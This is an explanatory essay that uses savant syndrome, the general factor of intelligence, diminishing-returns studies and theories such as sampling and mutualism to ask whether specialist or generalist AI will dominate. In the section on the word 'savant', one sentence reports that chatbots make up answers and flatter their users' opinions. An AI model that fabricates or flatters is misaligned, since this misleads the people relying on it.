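# What savant syndrome and the general factor of intelligence suggest about specialist versus generalist AI

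## What is being compared, and why would human intelligence bear on AI?

In savant syndrome, a person with a developmental condition such as autism, or with a brain injury, has a skill far above their own general level. The general factor of intelligence, usually written *g*, is a statistical summary of a much more common pattern, in which people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists have studied both for more than a century. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have drawn on both to guess whether systems built for one kind of task or systems that handle many will dominate.

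### Two test profiles

FC, an autistic man in France, shows the savant pattern clearly. At five he had not spoken a word, and as an adult he does repetitive work in a centre for disabled people. *Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia* (Bouvet, Donnadieu and colleagues, 2014) reports that he named all 60 musical notes played to him without a reference note, and gave the correct weekday for 18 of 20 dates between 1993 and 2031. He also has his own method for adding large numbers in his head, which is to treat them as seconds. He converts 2,932 to 48 minutes and 52 seconds, for example, and adds 1,728 and 2,932 to get 1 hour, 17 minutes and 40 seconds, or 4,660.

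FC scored 68 on the WAIS-III, a standard intelligence test for adults. An IQ score shows where a person ranks among people of about the same age. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. About two-thirds of people therefore score between 85 and 115, and roughly one in fifty scores below 70. The overall score combines a set of subtests, each scaled to an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3.

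*Discrepancies in Wechsler Adult Intelligent Scale III profile* (Takeda, Nakashima and Tsuji, 2020) reports scores on the same test for 40 typically developing adults in Japan, whose average IQ was 106. The table sets their average subtest scores beside FC's to show an ordinary profile for comparison.

| Subtest | FC | Average of 40 typical adults |
|---|---|---|
| Information (general knowledge) | 1 | 10.5 |
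| Letter-number sequencing | 1 | 10.6 |
| Vocabulary | 2 | 11.7 |
| Picture arrangement | 2 | 10.4 |
| Digit symbol-coding | 2 | 10.8 |
| Symbol search | 2 | 11.4 |
| Similarities | 3 | 11.7 |
| Comprehension | 4 | 11.9 |
| Picture completion | 6 | 10.1 |
| Arithmetic | 7 | 10.6 |
| Digit span | 10 | 10.7 |
| Block design | 10 | 10.5 |
| Matrix reasoning | 11 | 10.8 |

The average profile of 40 people is smoother than any one person's. Only three of the 40 had index scores (the four part-scores for verbal, perceptual, memory and speed tasks) without a notable gap, and ten had verbal subtest scores at least eight points apart. The abstract *Within-Person Test Score Distributions*, which covers 327 healthy adults and 30 measures, reports that a person's scores usually scatter in a roughly normal, bell-shaped way around that person's own average.

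FC's IQ of 68 is harder to interpret. The WAIS-III does not test pitch or knowledge of calendars, so his IQ does not reflect his most striking skills. He also scored at the 95th percentile on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning with visual patterns, which makes 68 a doubtful summary of his general level.

Still, FC's profile suggests that an outstanding skill can exist without broad competence, so an AI developer might develop one skill to a very high level and leave out the rest. The ordinary profile suggests instead that abilities go together, and that a system good at one kind of thinking will probably be good at others, or can become so with little extra work.

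### Correlations, factors and savants

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. If everyone is as far above or below average on a vocabulary test as on an arithmetic test, the correlation is 1. If vocabulary scores don't help predict arithmetic scores, it is 0. People's scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, though far from perfectly, and psychologists call this the positive manifold.

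A factor is a dimension that researchers calculate from a table of correlations in order to summarise what several tests share. In the simplest version, a person's score on test *i* has two parts:

score on test *i* = λ*ᵢ* × *g* + *sᵢ*

Here *g* is the person's standing on the shared factor, *sᵢ* is the part of the score specific to that test, and λ*ᵢ* is the factor loading, which measures how strongly the test correlates with the factor. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another and all scores are on a common scale, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. Researchers start from the observed correlations and look for loadings that would reproduce them. The reference entry *general intelligence* on the forum LessWrong credits the psychologist Charles Spearman with discovering that one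 such factor correlated with each test more strongly than the tests correlated with one another, as in the example, where 0.8 and 0.7 both exceed 0.56.

The general factor, *g*, describes differences between people, whereas "general" intelligence in AI usually refers to the range of tasks that one system can handle. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 post on the same forum, argues that *g* reflects correlations between human abilities and does not imply that humans are good at everything. In a population of identical, very versatile people, everyone would be a generalist, but there would be no *g* because there would be no differences in scores to correlate.

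Savant syndrome is less precisely defined than an IQ score. *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* (Hughes, Ward and colleagues, 2018) defines it as remarkable talent in one or more domains together with a developmental condition, where the talent far exceeds the person's overall level of functioning. The paper reserves "prodigious" for skills that would also stand out in the general population. Most savant skills are in art, music, mental arithmetic, calendar calculation or memory. *Extraordinary minds* (Marsa, 2016) calls savant syndrome a loose term. Estimates of how many autistic people have such a skill range from one in ten to more than one in three. Much of that spread comes from the standard used, since a skill may far exceed a person's other abilities and still be unremarkable compared with other people's. In Scientific American's *Where do Savant Skills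 Come From?*, the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman describes a continuum from "splinter skills", such as memorising licence plates, to the prodigious cases, of which the literature documents fewer than 100.

### Specialist and generalist systems

Most of today's AI systems are neural networks, which are large webs of simple calculating units joined by adjustable connections. Training a network means giving it many examples and adjusting the strength of its connections when its output is wrong. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems.

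A specialist AI is a system trained or tuned for one kind of task, such as the software that steers a self-driving car. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) points out that this software would not produce a valid chess move if someone held a chessboard up to the car's cameras, and that the best chess program could not find its way to city hall. A generalist AI is one system trained to handle many kinds of task. For example, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT drafts letters, writes computer code, explains tax rules and describes photographs.

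The line between specialist and generalist AI is disputed, because breadth is a matter of degree and depends on how finely one divides up tasks. AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, looks like a specialist because it can't do everyday tasks such as writing a letter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, classes it as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to related jobs, such as predicting how proteins interact or where small molecules will bind to them.

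Writers on AI also use the word "savant", but they disagree about which systems it describes. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses it for any computing system that greatly exceeds humans in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator or a protein-folding predictor. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, applies it to chatbots because they can write ten pages in seconds and draw on much of the internet, yet make up answers and flatter their users' opinions in ways that most adults do not. The first use describes specialists, while Schneider applies the word to generalists because of their uneven profile, which a system of any breadth can have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same trait as "jagged" capability, with leading systems doing well on hard benchmarks but failing at some basic tasks.

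### Four ways to dominate

Whether specialists or generalists will "dominate" is a question with at least four meanings.

One comparison is of peak performance, meaning which kind of system does a given task best, regardless of the resources it uses or what else it can do. Chess is the standard example. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest human player, is no match for the best chess programs, and that writing a program to beat him is no longer particularly difficult.

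Systems can also be compared on cost per task. One that does a job slightly worse for a hundredth of the price will often be chosen, and Goldfeder and colleagues list excessive cost, along with unreliability and inaccuracy, among the reasons users will abandon a model. A specialist can be much cheaper, as a calculator is for multiplication. But a generalist can also be the cheaper option. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Spread over enough different tasks, even that may cost less than building a separate system for each one, with its own data, engineers and upkeep.

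Specialist and generalist AI can also be compared by how much they are used. The same assessment estimates that almost a billion people used general-purpose AI in their daily lives as of early 2026, far more than will ever use a protein-folding program. But the comparison depends on what is counted. A fraud filter may check every payment a bank handles, yet nobody who pays by card thinks of themselves as its user. Counting people therefore favours systems that people talk to, which might not be true of counting decisions.

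Power in the world is the hardest of the four to measure. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* offers a toy model. Suppose that an AI has three abilities, social, spatial and scientific, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and that its power is the product of the three. A balanced system at (10, 10, 10) has a power of 1,000, and a lopsided one at (100, 5, 5) has 2,500. If both take the same effort to build, the lopsided system is more powerful, even though a low score in any one ability reduces the product. This result depends on the assumption about effort. If the same effort could produce (14, 14, 14), the balanced system would be more powerful, at 2,744.

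One commenter on the post argues that a narrow system has only one way to gain power, which has to work, while a general system can search among many. Another notes that a purely narrow tool gains the general abilities of the person using it, so the power belongs to the person and the tool together.

These four contests can easily have different winners. A specialist could hold the record on a task while people use a generalist for most of the work, because it is good enough and they already have it open. A cheap specialist could do nearly all the work in some industry without giving its owner much influence outside it.

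### The two inferences

The argument from the general factor to generalist AI starts from the finding that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. On this view, the likely reason is that all the tasks draw on something in common. A machine with more of it would be better at everything, so the leading system at any particular task should be a broadly capable one. A related assumption, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel find in the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that all minds fit on one scale from less to more intelligent. Kurzweil expected narrow AI to grow steadily less narrow as engineers refined and combined their methods.

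The inference from savants to specialist AI starts with people like FC, who have one skill far above their other abilities. They show that high skill does not require high general ability. The skill may even grow at the expense of other abilities, if it takes up time, attention or brain tissue that would have served them. Engineers can deliberately make the same trade and take it much further than a person could, so the best system at each task should be one that does little else.

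Published versions of this argument tend to start from humans as a species. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that humans evolved to do a narrow range of survival tasks, that people feel general only because they cannot see their own blind spots, and that AI should specialise too. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, as reported in The New Atlantis, similarly claims that humans do not have general-purpose minds "and neither will AIs".

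Each inference needs a fact about people and an assumption that connects people to machines. For the general factor, the assumption is that whatever makes human abilities go together is also at work in AI systems. If so, systems that score well on one benchmark should tend to score well on others, and broadly trained systems should eventually outperform specialists at the specialists' own tasks. For savants, the assumption is that a machine's skills can develop independently of each other, as FC's sense of pitch did. If so, a narrowly trained system should stay better at the task it was trained for than a broadly trained one, even when the broad one has far more data and computing power.

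## How strongly do human abilities go together?

Both inferences depend on how closely human abilities go together, which psychologists have been measuring since 1904.

### From Spearman's table to Carroll's hierarchy

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, found that children's results in seemingly unrelated school subjects all correlated positively. doc.surf's *g factor psychometrics*, an online reference article, reprints the correlations among six measures, including pitch discrimination (the ability to tell two tones apart), and each measure's loading on *g*.

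| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch discrimination | Loading on *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | | | | | | 0.96 |
| French | 0.83 | | | | | 0.88 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | | 0.80 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | | 0.75 |
| Pitch discrimination | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | | 0.67 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

One factor reproduces this table well. It predicts a correlation of 0.77 between classics and English, the product of their loadings, and the observed correlation is 0.78. The largest error among the 15 pairs is about 0.06.

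A stricter check compares ratios of correlations. If *g* is all that these measures share, classics should correlate more strongly than maths with every other measure, and by the same ratio each time, because the other measure's loading appears in both correlations and cancels out. The fit is good but not perfect. The ratio is 1.24 for French, 1.22 for English and 1.24 for music, close to the 1.28 that the loadings predict, but it is 1.47 for pitch discrimination.

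A single factor doesn't fully explain the correlations in larger collections of tests. Two verbal tests, or two tests of imagining shapes in space, usually correlate more strongly with each other than their *g* loadings predict. Researchers explain the extra correlation with group factors, which some tests share but not all. In *Human cognitive abilities* (1993), the psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 data sets from over seventy years of research and arranged the results in three levels, with many narrow abilities at the bottom, fewer broad abilities above them, and *g* at the top.

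The Woodcock–Johnson tests, a widely used American series, follow a scheme derived partly from Carroll's. They measure seven broad abilities: acquired knowledge, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, visual processing, short-term memory, auditory processing, speed on simple tasks, and retrieval from long-term memory (Hajovsky, Niileksela and colleagues, 2023, *Do Cognitive–Achievement Relations Vary by General Ability Level?*). Each broad ability covers several narrow ones. For instance, the visual processing score combines a test of mentally manipulating shapes with a test of recognising pictures.

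Researchers still argue about the middle level. *Revisiting Carroll's Survey of Factor-Analytic Studies* reanalyzes some of Carroll's data sets with more modern methods. It concludes that Carroll probably extracted too many broad factors from most of them, and that almost none of those factors added much information beyond *g*.

The evidence for the top level is firmer. Carroll thought that the *g* in any data set depends partly on the tests used, so it could in principle change from one test battery to another. In practice it changes little. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) gave three batteries to one group of people and found that the three *g* factors correlated perfectly. *Still just 1 g* (2008) reports a similar result with five batteries. Floyd, Reynolds and colleagues (2013), in *Are the general factors from different child and adolescent intelligence tests*, compared six tests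 across five samples. Three of the correlations between general factors exceeded 0.95, and two others were 0.92 and 0.89.

These figures describe the estimated factors. Actual IQ scores from two batteries agree less closely, because measurement error and the specific content of each battery's tests also affect the scores. A broad battery reduces the influence of that content, because the content raises a person's score on some tests and lowers it on others, and these effects partly average out.

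### How much of the variance is *g*?

Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) write in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* that the general factor of intelligence, *g*, usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in intelligence tests. Its share of the variance in a single test is the square of that test's loading on *g*. Researchers dispute whether *g* causes the correlations between tests or results from them, but its share is the same either way.

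To see how the figure arises, suppose that tests A, B, C and D have *g* loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and have nothing else in common. For each of the six pairs of tests, the correlation is then the product of the two loadings.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.56 | | |
| C | 0.48 | 0.42 | |
| D | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The squared loadings are 0.64, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.25. They add up to 1.74, and dividing by the number of tests, four, gives 0.435, so *g* accounts for 43.5% of the variance.

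Many studies instead report the share of the total variance that the first principal component accounts for. This component is a weighted sum of the test scores, with weights chosen to make the sum's variance as large as possible. The squares of the weights must add up to 1. For these four tests the best weights are about 0.55, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.43, which give the sum a variance of 2.27. The four tests have a total variance of 4, so the component accounts for about 57% of it.

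The same six correlations therefore yield 43.5% or 57%, depending on the method. The first component gives the higher figure because it is calculated from the whole of each score, including the part specific to that test. Even four unrelated tests, which have no general factor, would have a first component that accounts for 25% of their variance, because each test contributes a quarter of the total.

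The gap narrows as the number of tests grows. If *n* tests all have the same loading λ, then

component share = λ² + (1 − λ²) / *n*

When a general factor explains 43.5% of the variance in test scores, the first principal component explains about 58% with four such tests but only 47.5% with fourteen. A percentage for *g* therefore means little unless the reader knows the method and the number of tests. The same is true of any general factor that researchers compute from AI benchmarks.

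A share of 40 to 60% also means that one person's abilities can be quite uneven. If all loadings were equal, a share of that size would mean correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 between tests. If two tests correlate at 0.5 and their scores follow the usual bell curve, people who score two standard deviations above average on one (roughly the top 2%) will on average score one standard deviation above the mean on the other. About one in eight of them will score below average on it.

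### Do abilities separate at higher levels?

All these shares are averages over people of very different ability. In the 1920s Spearman suggested that *g* might be stronger at the low end of ability than at the high end, an idea later researchers named Spearman's law of diminishing returns. Arden and Plomin (2007) recount in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood* that he based this on a comparison of children then called "normal" and "defective". Instead of an explanation, he offered the analogy that giving a steam engine twice as much coal does not double its speed. If the law holds, the most able people should have the most uneven profiles.

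The traditional method divides people into high and low scorers on one test, then computes the first principal component of the remaining tests in each half. Researchers avoid dividing people by their total score because that would itself create negative correlations between tests. Ian Deary and colleagues used this method in 1996 with 10,535 Irish schoolchildren who had taken eight aptitude tests, according to *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance* (Sorjonen and Melin, 2020). Arden and Plomin used it with British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10, with four tests at each age, placing one twin from each pair in sample A and the other in sample B. The table gives the share of variance that the first component explains in each half.

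| Group and dividing test | Low scorers | High scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Irish schoolchildren, verbal reasoning | 43.6% | 36.2% |
| Irish schoolchildren, numerical ability | 46.2% | 40.9% |
| Irish schoolchildren, space relations | 52.9% | 46.2% |
| British twins aged 7, sample A, vocabulary | 45.9% | 42.3% |
| British twins aged 9, sample A, puzzles | 53.3% | 50.2% |
| British twins aged 10, sample A, vocabulary | 54.5% | 50.6% |

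The low scorers have the larger component in every row, but the size of a component also depends on the number of tests. The component for the twins covers only three tests, and three unrelated tests would give 33%. The figures for seven-year-olds therefore correspond to average correlations of only about 0.19 among low scorers and 0.13 among high scorers. The Irish children were divided by their verbal reasoning scores, which left seven tests, and the same calculation gives about 0.34 for low scorers and 0.26 for high scorers. In both studies the correlations are weaker among high scorers but still positive.

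Arden and Plomin found the difference statistically significant only at age 7, and mainly among girls. At ages 9 and 10 it was in the same direction in both samples but could have arisen by chance. Among nine-year-old girls in sample B, it was slightly reversed.

Results are similarly mixed across the wider literature. Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues (2021) report in *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* that a 2017 meta-analysis by Blum and Holling found the tendency overall, but that only a little more than half of the many studies it pooled confirmed it directly. Korneev and colleagues also cite an objection from Hartung and colleagues that the meta-analysis left out recent studies with newer statistical methods.

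The traditional method can also make Spearman's law appear where it doesn't hold. Sorjonen and Melin gave 10,000 simulated people a true level of *g* and 15 test scores, then multiplied all of each person's scores by a number between 0 and 1 to represent low motivation, illness or trouble with the language of the test. The simulated abilities didn't follow Spearman's law, yet the low scorers still had the larger first component. Such disturbances lower all of a person's scores, so the people most affected tend to land in the low group, where differences in the size of the disturbance make scores rise and fall together. When Sorjonen and Melin removed the disturbance, the pattern disappeared.

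Newer methods fit one model to everybody instead of cutting the sample in two. They look for three signs: estimated *g* scores with a longer tail at the low end, more variation among people with high *g* in the part of the scores that *g* doesn't explain, and loadings that fall as *g* rises. These methods are less likely to mistake a disturbance for Spearman's law, but they still can. All three signs appeared in 81% of 1,000 simulations in which the disturbance affected a few people strongly and most people hardly at all, which is a realistic picture of a testing session. Sorjonen and Melin don't claim that every published result is an artefact, and they note that the disturbance might be a real weakness in some general mental process. In that case, Spearman's law would be true and their simulation would show how it arises.

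Korneev and colleagues produced a false effect in another way. They simulated a sample with too many able people and no diminishing returns, then applied a routine adjustment that makes scores follow the bell curve. The result looked almost the same as data with diminishing returns built in. They also had test scores from 11,335 recruits to military schools, but these tests contained more easy questions than hard ones, which could explain at least part of the apparent effect in those scores.

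A later paper, *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* (Sorjonen, Madison and Melin, 2021), examined two of the newer signs of diminishing returns in data on intelligence tests, reaction times, decathlon results and incomes. The two signs appeared together in only about 1% of 2,469 subsamples, and conditions that made one more likely made the other less likely. So the newer methods may miss diminishing returns that exist, just as the older method may find them where they don't.

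The largest recent study, *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* (Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey, 2025), analysed 17,979 American children who took tests up to seven times between kindergarten and fifth grade. The tests covered mathematics, reading, science, working memory and cognitive flexibility (the ability to switch between rules). The model allowed each further step up in *g* to add more or less to a test score than the step before. Of 34 estimates, 26 showed diminishing returns, six showed no clear change in either direction, and two showed increasing returns.

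However, the bends were small. In fifth grade, the mathematics test had a loading of 0.84 on *g* and a bend of −0.12, and the bend for reading was practically zero. Uneven motivation or illness could also produce such bends, as they did in Sorjonen and Melin's simulations.

Age made more difference than ability level. The loadings on *g* showed no general trend from kindergarten to fifth grade, although the one for working memory fell from 0.72 to 0.60. The loadings on the specific factors grew. The one for mathematics rose from about zero at the start of kindergarten to 0.41 by fourth grade, and the one for working memory rose from 0.08 to 0.54. By fourth grade the specific factor accounted for roughly 17% of the variance in mathematics scores, compared with about 70% for *g*. Bardach and colleagues think that schooling and children's own interests create these differences. They had only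 one test for each subject, so some of the growth may be specific to the test rather than to mathematical or reading ability.

Together, these studies make it plausible, though not certain, that *g* is slightly weaker among people of higher ability. None of them suggests that abilities become unrelated among the most able.

### What do specific strengths add?

If *g* matters slightly less among abler people, their specific strengths might matter more. Hajovsky and colleagues tested this for reading with two nationally representative American samples of 4,470 and 3,891 pupils, from kindergarten to the end of secondary school. They sorted the pupils by general ability into low (the bottom quarter), average and high (the top quarter) groups. General ability had more relative weight in the low group, and broad abilities such as acquired knowledge had more in the other two. But once the researchers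 removed the part of the broad abilities that reflects *g*, the effects of those abilities were about the same in all three groups, so specific strengths had more relative weight among abler pupils only because *g* had less.

Other studies disagree about whether specific abilities predict achievement better in people with high or low *g*. Hajovsky and colleagues describe German research in which broad abilities noticeably improved the prediction of school grades only for pupils with high IQs. They also describe a study of the American medical school entrance test in which narrow abilities predicted later grades better among students with lower *g*, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Bardach and colleagues similarly found that a specific strength raised a child's score more if the child had lower *g* in 23 of 34 estimates, which suggests that knowing a subject well can partly make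 up for lower general ability.

The case for specific abilities is stronger when predicting what people do over decades. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) states that they improve long-term forecasts beyond what *g* provides. The best-known source on very able people is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project that has spent decades following people who scored exceptionally well on reasoning tests in early adolescence. The balance of their strengths has helped to predict the kind of work they later excel at. Those stronger in mathematical than in verbal reasoning have tended towards science and engineering, and those with the opposite balance towards the humanities.

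This kind of tilt is very different from FC's profile. An adolescent with an exceptional mathematical score and a lower verbal score may still outscore most classmates on both. The tilt helps predict which field someone will choose and do well in, while the high general level helps in every field.

### Did top performers specialise early?

*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025), a review in the journal *Science*, examined whether people reach the top of a field by concentrating on it from childhood, which test scores can't show. It used 19 data sets on 34,839 adults who had reached international level, including Olympic athletes, Nobel laureates, leading chess players and famous composers.

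Early stars and adult stars were mostly different people. Of the athletes who competed internationally as juniors, 82% never did so as seniors, and 72% of senior internationals had not been junior internationals. Güllich and colleagues describe the groups as nearly 90% different because the number of people in both is about 12% of the number in at least one. The figures are similar for the world's top ten chess players under 14 and the top ten adults.

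This measure exaggerates the difference when one group is much larger than the other. Using data from the tradition of the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, the review reports that children in the top 1% for cognitive ability and adults in the top 5% for earnings are 99% different people. Even if every one of those children had become a top earner, the two groups would still have been 80% different by this measure, because the adult group is five times as large. Early success is still a strong sign of later success. Young athletes who reached international junior championships were 49 times as likely as other young athletes to reach senior ones. These junior competitors are a minority of senior internationals because they make up less than 1% of young athletes.

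The evidence on specialisation comes from comparing the very best adults with those just below them. World-class athletes had practised their main sport less, and other sports more, than national-class athletes. The world-class athletes had taken part in an average of two other sports over nine years of childhood and adolescence. Nobel laureates had studied or worked in a wider range of fields than winners of national science awards. The difference in broad practice was 0.51 standard deviations in athletics, 0.58 in science and 0.39 in music. The music figure comes from 911 operas by 59 composers. An opera tended to be more successful if its composer had written more works across all genres, and less successful if the composer had already written many operas of the same type.

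Among juniors the pattern was reversed. The best young athletes had started their sport earlier, practised it more and done less of anything else.

The best adults also progressed more slowly at first. In a comparison of only 24 chess players, those who ranked in the world's top three over the past decade had peak ratings 48 points higher than those ranked fourth to tenth, but at 14 their ratings had been 62 points lower. Güllich and colleagues suggest that a broad start might help because people who try several fields are more likely to find one that suits them, may become better at learning, and run less risk of burnout and injury.

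Each of these people eventually specialised and won their medals or prizes in one field, which many had practised a great deal when young. The review is about how early and how completely they specialised.

Critics think much of the pattern may come from how researchers chose the people they studied. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), a Danish blog post, quotes Michel Nivard's objection that early and adult performance go together in the whole population, and that looking only at the elite reverses the relationship. Suppose that joining the elite takes 10 points, which can come from an early head start or from later improvement, and that the two are unrelated among young players as a whole. Someone with a head start of 2 needs at least 8 points of later improvement, while someone with a head start of 7 needs only 3. Among those who make it, a small head start will therefore tend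 to go with a large later improvement, even though starting slowly did not help them improve.

*Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint, supports this criticism with simulations and with long-term data from chess and athletics. The distortions it reports depend heavily on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite. But selection doesn't necessarily explain all of the review's findings. In the simplest case, where peak performance rises steadily with early performance and researchers select people on their peak alone, the relationship among the elite weakens but doesn't reverse. Güllich and colleagues considered whether a narrow range of scores or the drift of extreme scores towards the average could explain their findings. They rejected both, because neither would produce a negative relationship between early and peak performance. The 49-fold advantage of junior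 internationals avoids the problem because it comes from a comparison with all other young athletes, including those who never reached the elite.

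## Why do human abilities go together?

The positive manifold, the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others, is among the most replicated findings in psychology, but researchers disagree about its cause. People may differ in a single capacity that every test uses, or each test may draw on many small mental elements, some of which other tests also use. According to a 2006 theory, abilities start out independent and help one another grow. According to a 2016 theory, tests with different content share a limited set of attention and control processes.

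Part of the disagreement is about whether *g* is a cause or a summary. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, illustrate the difference with thermometers and economic indexes. A factor analysis of readings from several mediocre thermometers in many places will find one factor, temperature, which exists apart from the thermometers and causes their readings. An economic index also condenses many figures into one, but a high index doesn't cause a company to do well. According to Conway and colleagues, most models of intelligence treat *g* as a cause, like temperature.

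### One underlying capacity

Spearman thought that people differ in a kind of mental energy that every intellectual task uses. On this view the *g* in the factor equation is a real quantity, and tests correlate because they all depend on it. Later researchers replaced mental energy with processing speed, brain size or the capacity of working memory, which holds information for a few seconds while a person uses it. In 2007 Rex Jung and Richard Haier proposed a network of frontal and parietal brain regions as the basis instead.

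Processing speed could help explain why human abilities go together. Solving a problem takes many small steps, and intermediate results fade from memory. Someone who completes each step faster can finish more of them before earlier results fade, whether the problem involves words, numbers or shapes.

The best evidence for a single capacity is that the general factors from different test batteries agree closely, as they would if every battery measured the same real quantity.

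The main objection to explaining *g* by a single capacity is that nobody has found that capacity. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues agree that speed, brain size and similar variables play a large part in intelligence, but note that the field has not accepted any of them as the cause of *g*. Troche, von Gugelberg and colleagues (2021) add in *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* that no known process correlates perfectly with *g*. Single-capacity theories also explain little about how *g* develops in a child.

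### Many small elements

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear even when no single capacity produces it. In his theory, the mind contains many independent elements, which he called bonds, and each test uses some of them. Two tests correlate because they use some of the same bonds.

The size of the correlation follows from counting. Suppose that there are *N* elements, that people's standing on each is independent of their standing on the others, and that a test score is the sum of the elements the test uses. If one test draws a random fraction *p*₁ of the elements and another draws *p*₂, they will share about *p*₁*p*₂*N*. The shared elements make up the covariance of the two scores, and each test's variance is proportional to the number of elements it uses. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives

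correlation = *p*₁*p*₂*N* / √(*p*₁*N* × *p*₂*N*) = √(*p*₁*p*₂)

With 1,000 elements, two tests that each use half of them will share about 250 of their 500, and will correlate at 0.5.

In this formula, √*p* takes the place of a factor loading. Tests that draw 64% and 49% of the elements correlate at 0.56, as do two tests with *g* loadings of 0.8 and 0.7. A researcher who sees only the correlations can't tell whether shared elements or *g* produced them.

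Thomson compared two tables of correlations among ten imaginary tests. In one, all ten tests shared 19 elements, which formed a true general factor, while the other had no general factor. The first and last tests correlated at 0.110 in one table and 0.112 in the other. Some pairs differed more, but the average difference was only 0.016, and Thomson calculated that it would take at least about 1,000 people to reduce sampling error to that level.

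Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, two psychologists who defended *g*, raised several objections to the sampling theory. If a high loading means that a test uses many elements, then narrow tests should have low loadings, but some have high ones. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards look like nearly the same task, yet scores on the two correlate only modestly. Brain damage may be the hardest problem for the theory. If two tests each use a random half of 1,000 elements, destroying 100 elements at random would remove about 50 from each test, so damage should not ruin performance on one and spare the other. Yet brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest. Van der Maas and colleagues, in their 2017 paper, doubt that all the facts behind these objections are robust. They also think it is nearly impossible to build a test that uses only one ability, so some sampling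 must occur.

Another objection comes from *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025). Tredoux points out that Thomson explicitly declined to present bonds as an accurate description of how the mind physically works, and argues that Thomson had no rival theory and was restating Spearman's ideas from another starting point. That is fair as far as the correlations go, but the two theories have different implications for brain research. Spearman's theory implies that researchers should look for one property that varies between people, whereas Thomson's implies that they should expect thousands of small ones.

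### Abilities that help each other grow

Van der Maas and colleagues took their 2006 theory, mutualism, from the study of ecosystems. If biologists compared several small lakes and found that those with cleaner water also tended to have more kinds of plants and fish, a factor analysis would yield a general factor of lake quality. That factor need not come from a single substance, because clean water helps plants and the plants help fish.

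Mental abilities might support each other in the same way. A child with a better short-term memory can develop better strategies for solving problems, and better strategies make more efficient use of short-term memory. Van der Maas and colleagues describe the growth of each ability with an equation from population biology:

d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *aᵢxᵢ*(1 − *xᵢ*/*Kᵢ*) + *aᵢ* Σ *Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ*/*Kᵢ*

Here *xᵢ* is the current level of ability *i*, *aᵢ* sets its speed of growth, and *Kᵢ* is the limit it would reach without support from the others. *Mᵢⱼ* is how strongly ability *j* supports ability *i*, and the sum covers all the other abilities. The first term alone gives an S-shaped curve that levels off at *Kᵢ*. The second term adds growth in proportion to the levels of the other abilities.

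With two abilities and equal support *m* in both directions, growth stops when

*x*₁ = *K*₁ + *mx*₂ and *x*₂ = *K*₂ + *mx*₁

Solving these gives *x*₁ = (*K*₁ + *mK*₂)/(1 − *m*²), and the same for *x*₂ with the two limits swapped. Each adult ability therefore depends on both limits. If the limits are independent and vary equally across people, the variance of each ability is proportional to 1 + *m*² and their covariance to 2*m*, so

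correlation = 2*m* / (1 + *m*²)

For *m* = 0.25 this is about 0.47, even though nothing general varies between people at the start.

When more abilities support each other, much weaker support is enough to make them correlate. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each, setting the limits on each person's abilities independently and every support strength to 0.05. The adult abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a model with one general factor fitted them well. Two abilities with the same support would correlate at only 0.10. The result held when some of the interactions were slightly harmful. When the researchers strengthened support within four groups of abilities and weakened it between them, four group factors appeared below *g*, much as in Carroll's hierarchy.

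In this model, two people can reach the same *g* for different reasons. One may have had an unusually high limit on memory and the other on language, and in each case that strength helped their other abilities grow. A person's *g* is roughly a weighted sum of all their limits, so van der Maas and colleagues don't expect anyone to find a single biological variable that matches it.

Mutualism also fits the weak link between infant and adult scores. In 1949 Nancy Bayley found essentially no correlation between test scores in the first three years and scores at 18. In the model, starting levels and growth speeds affect early scores but not adult levels, which depend only on each ability's limit and how much the abilities support one another.

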